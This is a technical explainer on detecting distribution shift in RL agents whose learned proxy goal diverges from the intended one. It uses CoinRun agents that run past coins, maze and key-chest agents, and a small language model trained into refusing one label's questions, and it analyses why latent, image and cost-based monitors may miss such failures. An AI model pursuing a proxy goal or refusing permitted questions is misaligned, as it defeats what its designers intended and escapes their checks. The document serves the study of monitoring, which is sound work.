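# Out-of-distribution detection in agents' representations when a proxy goal and the intended goal diverge

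## Proxy goals, and what an alarm would have to detect

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that a machine-learning system has received an input from a different distribution than its training data. It matters for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, partly because they can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Pursuing a *proxy goal* earns the same reward as pursuing the *intended goal* throughout training, and the two diverge only later, in new conditions. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers move it to the middle of the level, a trained agent typically runs past or jumps over it and continues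 to the right-hand wall.

The agent gets past the obstacles as well as before, so its mistake is hard to spot until it has passed the coin. The change from the training levels to the new ones is a *distribution shift*, and many methods try to detect such shifts from the agent's internal activations, its action probabilities, its prediction errors, or the disagreement among several separately trained copies. It is much less clear whether any of these signals reacts when the two goals diverge, or only when the screen looks strange.

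### How such an agent learns

An agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ when the agent observes $s$. In CoinRun, $s$ is the image on the screen and $a$ is a move such as running right or jumping. After each move the game returns a *reward*, which is 10 if the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onwards, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The original CoinRun experiments used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of about 9.05.

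Actor-critic methods train an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates the value function. The original experiments used one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). After the agent plays for a while, PPO compares how each action turned out with what the critic predicted. Actions that did better than predicted become more probable, and the others less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too early on a single action. The actor and critic both take their input from a shared network, which turns the pixels of the screen into a list of numbers called *latent activations*. Anything about the scene that influences the agent's choice of action has to pass through these activations.

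This procedure cannot separate the two goals if the training levels do not. When the coin always sits by the right-hand wall, a policy that seeks coins and a policy that seeks the wall make the same moves, collect the same rewards and undergo the same updates. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution that the designers use for training. They prove that if a training method might produce any fully capable agent in such an environment, it might also produce one that pursues the other goal elsewhere. The proof shows only that this is possible, and which goal an agent ends up with depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, and partly on chance.

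### Goal misgeneralization and loss of capability

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new conditions where that goal no longer matches the intended one. Koch, Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this explicitly in deep reinforcement learning, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They called it an objective robustness failure and later adopted the current name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Both groups say an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal fits its behaviour well, without assuming that the network explicitly represents the goal.

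Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little more tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. Otherwise, the failure is a lack of skill. One of their experiments produces both failures in the same agent. They trained it in a 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped the expert for a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot through the obstacles and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by standing still. A monitor that looks for clumsy or erratic behaviour would have a good chance of catching the first failure but very little chance of catching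 the second.

Koch and colleagues also tried to measure the distinction. In a 20-by-20 gridworld, they compared two possible sources of a recorded path. One was an agent heading for some goal, and the other was a "device", a fixed table that maps what lies directly ahead to a move. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a path that led competently to where the goal used to be, and 0.067 for a path that wandered at random after the starting point had moved. However, the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

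### The original experiments

For their main tests, Koch and colleagues adapted Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, then changed one feature of the environment.

In CoinRun, they moved the coin to a random position within reach. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. Such accidents are common. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that cycles at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The success rate on moved-coin levels is therefore very weak evidence about the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues reached the same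 conclusion with a different check, in which their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and counted how often each agent missed the coin and went on to the end. They separately counted deaths and episodes in which the agent got stuck, as failures of capability. Agents missed the coin less often as the share of randomised levels rose, and most of the drop occurred by 2%. That figure does not carry over to other games. In three gridworlds, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that ordinary training needed around 10% of such levels in two cases and 1% in the third.

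The first of two maze experiments resembles CoinRun. A piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers suggest that in both CoinRun and this maze, the agent learned a simple rule about position instead of a visual feature. The second experiment removed the position cue by training the agent to reach a yellow gem in random locations. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went for the star, preferring colour to shape, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

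More recent work suggests that this preference was particular to the set-up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of given colours and shapes, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to guide the agents more than colour did. Their choices were also orderly enough that one score per object could predict, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Agents under distribution shift therefore often behave coherently even where training never constrained the choice, but it is hard to guess in advance which feature they will follow.

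In the fourth environment, keys and chests, the proxy goal of collecting keys was imperfect even in training. The agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

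In CoinRun, the actor and critic can also learn different proxies. Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. "Reach the wall" describes the critic well, and "move right" describes the actor. Both proxies lead to the same moves on ordinary moved-coin levels, so the difference mostly doesn't matter there. However, a signal taken from the critic need not reflect the goal that drives the agent's behaviour.

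The pattern also occurs outside games. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model deliberately built to show it. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label raised accuracy from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with another label fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions with the second label, but training had selected a behavior of refusing them.

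### First divergence in one CoinRun episode

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a whole level as distinguishing the goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended one. An alarm needs the same distinction for a single timestep. Let $A_P(s)$ be the set of best actions in situation $s$ for the proxy goal, and $A_I(s)$ the set for the intended goal. The *first divergence* is the first timestep at which $A_P(s)$ contains an action that $A_I(s)$ does not.

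Shah and colleagues illustrate one such episode. At step 1 the agent stands at the left end of the level, with the coin somewhere in the middle and the wall beyond it, so running right serves both goals. After step 20 the agent faces a crate and a green monster, and getting past them also serves both goals. By step 36 the agent is about to reach the coin.

Whether the goals diverge depends on where the coin lies. If it is in the agent's path to the wall, each move towards the wall is also a move towards the coin. The agent touches the coin and collects the full reward, so the goals never diverge, even though no training level looked like this. If the coin is on a ledge overhead, the goals first diverge at the step where the quickest way to the coin is to jump and the quickest way to the wall is to keep running underneath. Once the agent has passed the coin, the intended goal requires it to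 turn back, while the proxy goal requires it to go on. There is no coin at the wall to end the level, and Armstrong and colleagues observed their agent jumping against the wall with the coin visible behind it. An episode can last 1,000 timesteps, so this jumping can take up most of it.

An alarm therefore has only a short time to go off, between the moment the misplaced coin comes into view and the moment the agent should have acted on it. A bare wall with no coin beside it may well get a higher anomaly score, but the agent reaches it after missing the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, and it asked most often at that wall. A CoinRun agent can still walk back for the coin, but an alarm this late would not prevent harm in settings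 where the first wrong action does lasting damage.

### Scores, thresholds and delay

A detector gives each timestep a *novelty score*, which is higher for less familiar situations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets out conventions for reinforcement learning in which the experimenter fits the detector only on familiar episodes, then uses it to score new episodes step by step. The detector raises an alarm whenever the score $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

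Experimenters usually set the threshold $h$ at a percentile of the training scores. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of ordinary timesteps will exceed $h$ and count as *false alarms*. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Detection delay* is the number of timesteps between the onset of a change and the first alarm after it.

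A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that in a set of moved-coin episodes, the agent is jumping at the wall in 90% of timesteps. A detector scores all of these above every training step but cannot tell the remaining 10% from training at all. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, yet it has given no warning of any missed coin.

Early alarms can mislead too. A detector that ignores the screen and sounds at random on 5% of timesteps will sound within the first 36 steps in about 84% of episodes, since $1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$. The alarm rate near the first divergence is therefore informative only when compared with the rate at ordinary moments.

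Even that comparison needs care, because scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. A second study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), ran fifteen detectors on wholly normal episodes and labelled the later part of each as if a fault had occurred. Eight of the fifteen appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. The study corrects for this by comparing each score with the score at the same timestep of a twin episode, which has the same random seed and no fault. In CoinRun, the twin could be an episode on the same level with the coin back at the far right. An agent that ignores the coin should take nearly the same path in both episodes, so they should stay aligned until the agent touches a coin in one of them.

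With these terms the question has a precise form. Let $T$ be the timestep of first divergence and $w$ the number of steps for which the misplaced coin has been in view. A useful alarm is one for which

$$P\left(\max_{T-w \le t \le T} S_t \ge h\right)$$

is clearly higher in moved-coin episodes than over the same timesteps of their twins. Passing that test would still leave two explanations open, since the detector might be reacting to the conflict between the goals or merely to a coin in an odd place. Levels where the moved coin lies directly in the agent's path can separate them, because there the scene is new and the goals agree.

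The experimenter must also choose the detector and set its threshold without any knowledge of the test levels. Anyone who already has levels with misplaced coins can train a classifier to recognise them, or train the agent on them. The problem is harder when the designers do not know that the coin will move, or that its position ever mattered.

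## Unfamiliar appearance, new categories and changes that matter to the goal

If designers do not know what will change, they can only build a detector for general differences from the training data. Researchers have mostly studied such detectors for image classifiers, and they divide the differences into changes of appearance and new categories of object. A misplaced coin does not fit well into either group, so good results on image benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector would flag it.

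### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, and $P_{tr}$ and $P_{te}$ the training and test distributions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, set out the two standard terms. *Covariate shift* changes the images but leaves the labelling rule alone:

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

*Covariate shift* changes how inputs look but not which categories they belong to, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a pencil sketch of a dog. *Semantic shift* introduces categories that were absent from training, so the set of training labels $Y_{tr}$ and the set of test labels $Y_{te}$ don't overlap ($Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$). For example, if a classifier of dogs and vehicles receives a picture of a fried egg, every label it can give is wrong.

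Researchers do not all define semantic shift the same way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this definition excludes the fried egg, because pictures of new objects also change $P(x)$, the distribution of images.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined "out-of-distribution" and proposed a definition for whole distributions. A test distribution is OOD if all of its probability lies in a region that has zero probability in training. Moved-coin levels meet this definition if the coin never appears at the far right, where every training level had it. If the coin moved in only half of the test levels, the test distribution would no longer meet the definition, although the agent would do just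 as badly in that half.

### Goal-relevant novelty

For an agent, let $x$ be the screen and $y$ the correct action for the intended goal. Moving the coin changes the screens but not the rule "take the quickest safe route to the coin", so it is a covariate shift, as is a new background. It is not a semantic shift, because the agent has seen the coin, the platforms and the monsters before, just in a different arrangement.

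This classification depends on knowing what the designers intended. The training levels fit both the proxy goal and the intended goal, so they don't determine $P_{tr}(y \mid x)$ for a screen with a coin on a ledge halfway through the level.

*Goal-relevant novelty* describes the difference directly. A change from the training conditions is goal-relevant if it produces a situation $s$ in which the goals diverge:

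$$A_P(s) \not\subseteq A_I(s),$$

which means that some action is best for the proxy goal but not for the intended one. The condition does not mention how the screen looks or what kinds of object are on it. A new background is a covariate shift that leaves the two goals in agreement. A new species of monster that the agent must jump over like any other is a semantic shift, and it also leaves them in agreement. New objects can cause a conflict too. In the maze experiment where an agent trained on a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, the goals diverged if the designers wanted gems.

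A change can matter to the goal even if every input in deployment also appears in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* by how often the goals conflict. A level counts as a conflict if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible intended reward. Such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may end with any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible average intended reward there.

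For example, the coin might be misplaced in 1% of training levels and in all deployed ones. The agent might still run for the wall instead of the coin. But every deployed screen would resemble screens from training, so a detector that compares screens with the training data could only detect that such screens used to be rare.

### Four CoinRun cases

An experimenter can separate unfamiliar appearance from conflict between the goals by varying the background and the coin's position independently. In the table below, the agent seeks the wall, and a misplaced coin lies on a ledge away from the agent's path.

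| Background | Coin | Goals | Ideal alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Far right | Agree | Silent, apart from the false alarms that the threshold allows |
| New | Far right | Agree | Silent |
| Familiar | On a ledge | Diverge | Sounds after the coin comes into view and before the first divergence |
| New | On a ledge | Diverge | Sounds at the same point, in response to the coin |

The ideal alarm here would warn only about problems with the agent's goal. Operators will also want a warning if new colours confuse the agent so badly that it runs into lava, but that failure is a loss of capability. Training on more varied backgrounds might fix it, though the same training would do nothing for an agent that ignores coins.

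The case with both changes can easily mislead an experimenter. Suppose a detector gives an ordinary level a score of 1, adds 4 for a new background and 0.5 for a misplaced coin, and flags a level when its score reaches 3. In the order of the table, the scores are 1, 5, 1.5 and 5.5. The detector flags both levels with a new background but misses the misplaced coin on a familiar one. An experimenter who compared only the last case with the first would find perfect separation, an AUROC of 1. Across all four cases, the AUROC is still 0.75, because the levels with diverging goals outscore the others in three of the four possible pairs. Isolating the effect of the coin requires comparing levels with the same background, which means 1.5 against 1 and 5.5 against 5. Whether that difference of 0.5 is useful depends on how much the scores vary between ordinary levels.

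Even if a detector responds strongly to both changes, operators may not be able to tell from its output which one has occurred. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any detector that reduces an input to a single number in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If many different inputs share the same score, shifting probability from some of them to others doesn't change how often that score occurs. They use this to construct two distributions that differ from each other and from the training data, but produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data.

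The proof shows only that such distributions exist, and they need not include a new background and a misplaced coin. But the experiments suggest that the problem is common. Several detectors for a classifier of small photographs separated each kind of novel image from familiar ones, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. DISC, the researchers' own method, takes several measurements while an image-generating model reconstructs the input from noise. It can classify the type of shift as well as detect it, but it could identify a goal conflict only if the conflict affected those measurements.

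### What image detectors respond to

Most image benchmarks change the categories and the style of the pictures together, so researchers cannot tell from a high score which change the detector picked up. Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to separate the two changes. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 categories come from a larger collection called ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD takes its new categories from that same collection, so their photographs were gathered in the same way.

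The researchers removed every category that overlapped with the original thousand, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also left out living things, which the collection classifies inconsistently, and objects that are hard to tell apart in photographs, such as violins and violas. They tested nine detectors with 13 network architectures on the resulting 31,807 images in 637 classes.

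The simplest of these detectors, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags an input as novel when the classifier gives its top label a low probability. The newer ones use the classifier's raw outputs or its latent activations. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the newer detectors reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.798 for MSP. One that had beaten MSP by 0.055 on an older benchmark did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

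The detectors did much worse when familiar categories came in an unfamiliar style. The researchers mixed sketches of familiar objects with ordinary photographs of new ones, and counted a detector as correct if it scored the new objects as more novel. All nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. MSP had 0.464 and a nearest-neighbour method had 0.263, so the nearest-neighbour method scored the sketch as more novel than the new object in about 74% of pairs.

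Sketches may be further from ordinary photographs than the new objects are. To control for this, the researchers compared new categories with artistic renderings of familiar categories at equal distances from the training images, as measured by a separate network. Three newer detectors still responded more strongly to the renderings.

In one example, the classifier's confidence and three newer detectors all ranked a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, which ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of those images, but the three newer detectors ranked it as more familiar than only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%. One picture cannot establish how common this is, but a further test suggests that some of the sensitivity does not come from learning. With untrained,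 randomly initialised networks, detectors still scored blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD images was near chance.

Some researchers conclude that a detector should ignore covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced benchmarks in which familiar categories count as familiar even when their appearance changes. In one, a network trained on one set of handwritten digits had to accept digits from other sources and reject images of clothes, textures and scenes. A leading detector accepted all the clothes, textures and scenes as familiar.

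Zhang and colleagues later applied the same standard at a larger scale and found that the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10% for new categories that are hard to distinguish from the old ones, with MSP falling from 0.76 to 0.61. They argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog something new. Flagging it would also make the classifier less likely to answer when it might well be right.

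This standard makes sense for classifiers, but it would work badly in CoinRun. The new background and the misplaced coin are both covariate shifts with respect to the intended goal, so a full-spectrum benchmark would count an alarm about either as a mistake. The benchmark's designers would have to decide separately which changes in arrangement matter.

More recent work shows that ordinary changes of appearance still cause many detectors to fail. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrupted familiar and novel images in the same 15 ways, such as blur and noise. Methods that relied on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The two groups could still be separated along a direction in the latent activations, but that direction moved as the corruption changed. The paper's method, DART, follows the direction by keeping one running average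 for inputs it currently classes as familiar and another for those it classes as novel. On corrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was at least 0.09 higher than that of earlier methods.

DART first groups images using MSP, a measure of the model's confidence, and half of the images in its main tests were novel. If a CoinRun agent ran past a coin with its usual confidence, such a method would have little basis for that first grouping.

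### When detectors do follow meaning

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compare the boundary of a category to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. An "African bush elephant" is nominally a new category for a classifier that knows "African elephant", but it is hardly a new kind of thing. They measure how far each image has moved in content and in style instead of dividing images into familiar and novel.

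The researchers split the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, into one part for content and another for style. They learned this split from short texts whose subject and style they could vary separately. In each part, they then measured the distance of about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images from the training images. They used these distances to sort the ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic shift (change in content) and eight of covariate shift (change in style).

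Most of the eight detectors gained nearly 0.4 in AUROC between the lowest and highest levels of content remoteness. Changes in style had much less effect and usually made detection slightly worse. Two detectors barely responded to changes in content.

These results are compatible with those from ImageNet-OOD, because a detector's score can rise with both kinds of shift. As a simplification, suppose that

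$$S(x) = a\,d_{sem}(x) + b\,d_{cov}(x),$$

where $d_{sem}$ and $d_{cov}$ measure the semantic and covariate shift of an image and both weights are positive. Long and colleagues varied content over a wide range, while most styles stayed close to those in the training set, so the term $a\,d_{sem}$ accounted for most of the variation. In the sketch comparison, the familiar object has a large $d_{cov}$ and the new object a moderate $d_{sem}$, so the sketch can score higher.

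Real detectors don't always follow this formula. Long and colleagues suggest that mild changes of style make the content harder to recognise, while detectors treat extreme ones as novel in themselves. When they generated images in 51 styles, including paper cut-outs, several detectors did flag images more often as the styles became more extreme. On these images, one detector based on distance between latent activations responded slightly more to style than to content.

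The two kinds of shift also tend to occur together in ImageNet-21K. Of the images at the highest level of semantic shift, 898 had the most ordinary style and 38,703 had the most unusual. Long and colleagues warn that this correlation can distort evaluations of style-sensitive detectors, and they generated images partly to remove it.

Neither study tested agents, but together they suggest that a misplaced coin is a hard case for this family of detectors. The objects are familiar and the style is unchanged, so both terms in the formula are small. The detectors whose AUROC rose by nearly 0.4 cannot have scored much above 0.6 at the lowest level of semantic shift, since an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

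### Whether a cat is new

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate also depends on what the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. The shift is semantic because "cat" is not among the classifier's labels. But the same training would also produce a classifier that separates animals from vehicles. For that classifier, the cat is an animal with an unfamiliar appearance, and the shift is covariate. When building ImageNet-OOD, the researchers redefined each of the original thousand classes as the broadest category that would still separate it from the others, before choosing new classes.

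In a similar experiment, reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's activations lay from those of the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats' because the network had not learned the features needed to tell them apart. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the detector measured whether the activations were unusual, when its users wanted to know whether the image came from a new distribution.

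For an agent, the uncertain rule is its goal. An agent that has learned to head for the wall can treat a coin on a ledge as oddly placed scenery and find its way to the wall as easily as before, while one that has learned to seek coins can treat the level as another layout with a coin. Each rule determines what to do, so neither agent need find the situation difficult. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two rules, and an agent that has learned one has no evident need to represent the other.

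Designers can settle the case of the cat by deciding whether to treat cats as animals or as unknowns. The designers of a CoinRun agent have already made the equivalent decision in wanting the agent to get the coin, but they do not know which rule it learned. Different proxies make different changes dangerous, so designers cannot list the goal-relevant changes in advance without a guess about the proxy goal. For example, a maze agent that has learned to go to the upper right corner fails when the cheese moves. One that has learned to go to anything yellow may be unaffected by the move but fail when the cheese changes colour.

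### Defining novelty by its effect on performance

Another approach is to define novelty by the errors it causes. In image classification, this is called *failure detection*, and an input counts as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. Yang and colleagues re-evaluated their nine detectors by this standard, and MSP came first in every comparison. In the test with sketches, its AUROC rose from 0.464 to 0.768 only because the definition of a correct alarm changed, since its scores stayed the same. One newer detector had looked better than MSP at finding new categories largely because it scored misclassified photographs of familiar objects as more familiar, whereas a failure monitor should score them as less familiar.

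Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, extend the idea to robots. Let $C_E(\pi)$ be the cost, between 0 and 1, of running policy $\pi$ in environment $E$. For a robot arm, it might be 0 if the arm lifts a mug and 1 if it fails. A test distribution $D'$ is OOD relative to the training distribution $D$ if the policy's expected cost is higher there:

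$$\mathbb{E}_{E' \sim D'}\, C_{E'}(\pi) > \mathbb{E}_{E \sim D}\, C_E(\pi).$$

Their training method produces a policy and an upper bound $\overline{C}$ on its expected cost in training conditions, which holds with a chosen probability such as 99%. The robot then runs in $n$ new environments and records the cost of each. If the average exceeds $\overline{C}$ by $\tau$, the probability of an average that high in conditions no worse than training is at most $e^{-2n\tau^2}$. The detector raises an alarm when $e^{-2n\tau^2}$ falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

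A cost-based detector ignores harmless changes. In one test, the researchers rearranged the obstacles around a simulated drone without much changing its expected cost. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flagged 100% of the test sets and a detector based on raw outputs flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%. In a test with a real drone, the cost-based detectors also reported a shift with growing confidence as a fan blew harder across the drone's path, although wind does not appear in the depth images that its policy received.

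To do this, the detector has to observe the true cost after each run. Farid and colleagues consider this a mild assumption in robotics, where a depth sensor can measure how close the drone came to an obstacle and a camera can check whether the arm is holding the mug. The assumption is more demanding for goal misgeneralization, because the cost must measure the intended goal. A sensor that checked only whether the CoinRun agent reached the end of the level would record success every time.

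Even with the right sensor, the warning comes late. Let the cost be 1 for a missed coin and 0 otherwise, and let the training bound be 0.05. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin in about 59% of moved-coin levels, for an average cost of 0.41. This exceeds the bound by $\tau = 0.36$, and $e^{-2n\tau^2}$ first falls below 0.05 at $n = 12$. The agent would therefore miss about five coins over 12 levels before the warning came.

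The alarm also does not show why the cost went up. Wind makes a drone harder to control, and a misplaced coin exposes a wrong goal, but the alarm detects only a higher average cost in both cases. The agent could even miss a few coins because of its wrong goal without raising the average, if the new levels had fewer deadly obstacles and it survived to reach as many other coins.

Farid and colleagues suggest that future detectors might use predicted costs, so that a robot would not have to fail before the detector could respond. The costs would have to be predicted for the intended goal, and an agent's own critic may not do this. In the CoinRun experiment with a passable wall, the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall.

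Some newer robot policies contain a signal that can be used without observing costs. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) estimates how far a robot has got with its task from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper treats a lack of progress as a sign that something is wrong. It fits the estimate only on normal runs of six tasks. When the robot was disturbed, the estimate stopped rising as soon as the robot entered an unfamiliar state. The detector had an AUROC of 0.796 on one group of tasks and 0.833 on a second group, which the competing detectors had not been trained on.

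In these tests, the disturbance stopped the robot from making progress on its task. A CoinRun agent that seeks the wall can easily advance towards it while ignoring the coin. A progress estimate taken from that agent would probably keep rising as the agent ran past the coin, and level off only at the wall.

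## Measuring novelty in the agent's latent activations

An estimate of the agent's progress depends on the goal the agent has learned. A simpler approach is to check only whether the agent's latent activations resemble those from training. This requires no examples of what might go wrong and no measure of cost, but it can fail if the activations contain no trace of the misplaced coin, or if the trace is too weak to stand out from ordinary variation.

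### How to fit a detector

Let $f(s)$ be the list of $p$ activations that an observation $s$ produces in one layer of the network, usually the last layer before the outputs. The experimenter runs the trained agent on familiar levels, records $f(s)$ at each timestep, and fits a detector to the recorded lists.

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from an average, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to PPO agents playing Atari games. They group the recorded activations by the action the agent chose, then compute the mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of each group. The score of a new observation is its squared distance from the nearest group:

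$$M(s) = \min_a\, (f(s)-\mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (f(s)-\mu_a).$$

If the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance from an observation to its own group's mean follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. The experimenter can then look up the threshold instead of estimating it. With 50 dimensions, 95% of ordinary observations lie within a squared distance of about 67.5 of their own group's mean. An observation's score is its smallest squared distance to any group's mean, which can't exceed the distance to its own, so at most 5% of ordinary observations should cause a false alarm.

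A *nearest-neighbour* detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores the training activations and scores a new observation by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$S_k(s) = \lVert f(s) - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is that neighbour. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, use $k = 50$ and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. A few odd training examples can distort such a threshold. One collection of rock photographs included a marble countertop, and outliers like it pushed the threshold so high that the detector accepted many images that had nothing to do with rocks.

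*Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description) trains a new network $\phi$, with weights $W$, to map all familiar data close to a single point $c$. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the experimenter first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The average compressed code becomes the centre $c$. The experimenter then discards the reconstructing half and trains the rest to minimise

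$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \lVert W^l \rVert_F^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights in each layer $l$. The novelty score is the squared distance $\lVert \phi(x; W) - c \rVert^2$. The input $x$ can be the screen itself or the agent's activations $f(s)$, and researchers have tried Deep SVDD on CoinRun agents.

*Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) describes another version, which learns a sphere of radius $R$ around the centre $c$. Its loss for each example is $\nu R^2 + \max(0, \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 - R^2)$, so points inside the sphere don't change the network's weights. The larger $\nu$ is, the more the training favours a small sphere over one that encloses every point.

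The network could minimise its distance loss by mapping every input, including novel ones, to $c$. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes preventing this collapse as a recurring problem for such methods. The usual precautions, listed in *One-Class Classification* (2021), are to fix the centre in advance and to leave out bias terms, the constant offsets that would let the network output $c$ whatever its input. Even without a full collapse, the objective rewards the network for removing differences between familiar inputs, but not for keeping features that might become important later.

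### Identical activations give identical scores

Imagine two CoinRun screens that differ only in whether a coin lies on a ledge. A latent detector can miss the coin for the following reason:

1. If two observations produce the same activations, every score computed from those activations is the same.
2. Training for reward need not preserve a feature that never changes the best action.
3. In the original training levels, the coin was always beside the wall, so the question of whether to leave the path to the wall to fetch it never arose.
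4. A latent detector can therefore miss the feature that separates the proxy goal from the intended goal.

If two states produce the same activations at a layer, so that $f(s) = f(s')$, then $g(f(s)) = g(f(s'))$ for any detector $g$ whose only input is that layer. Better statistics cannot separate the two states, and neither can training $g$ on labelled examples of misplaced coins. A detector that also receives the screen, or the activations of an earlier layer, might still distinguish them.

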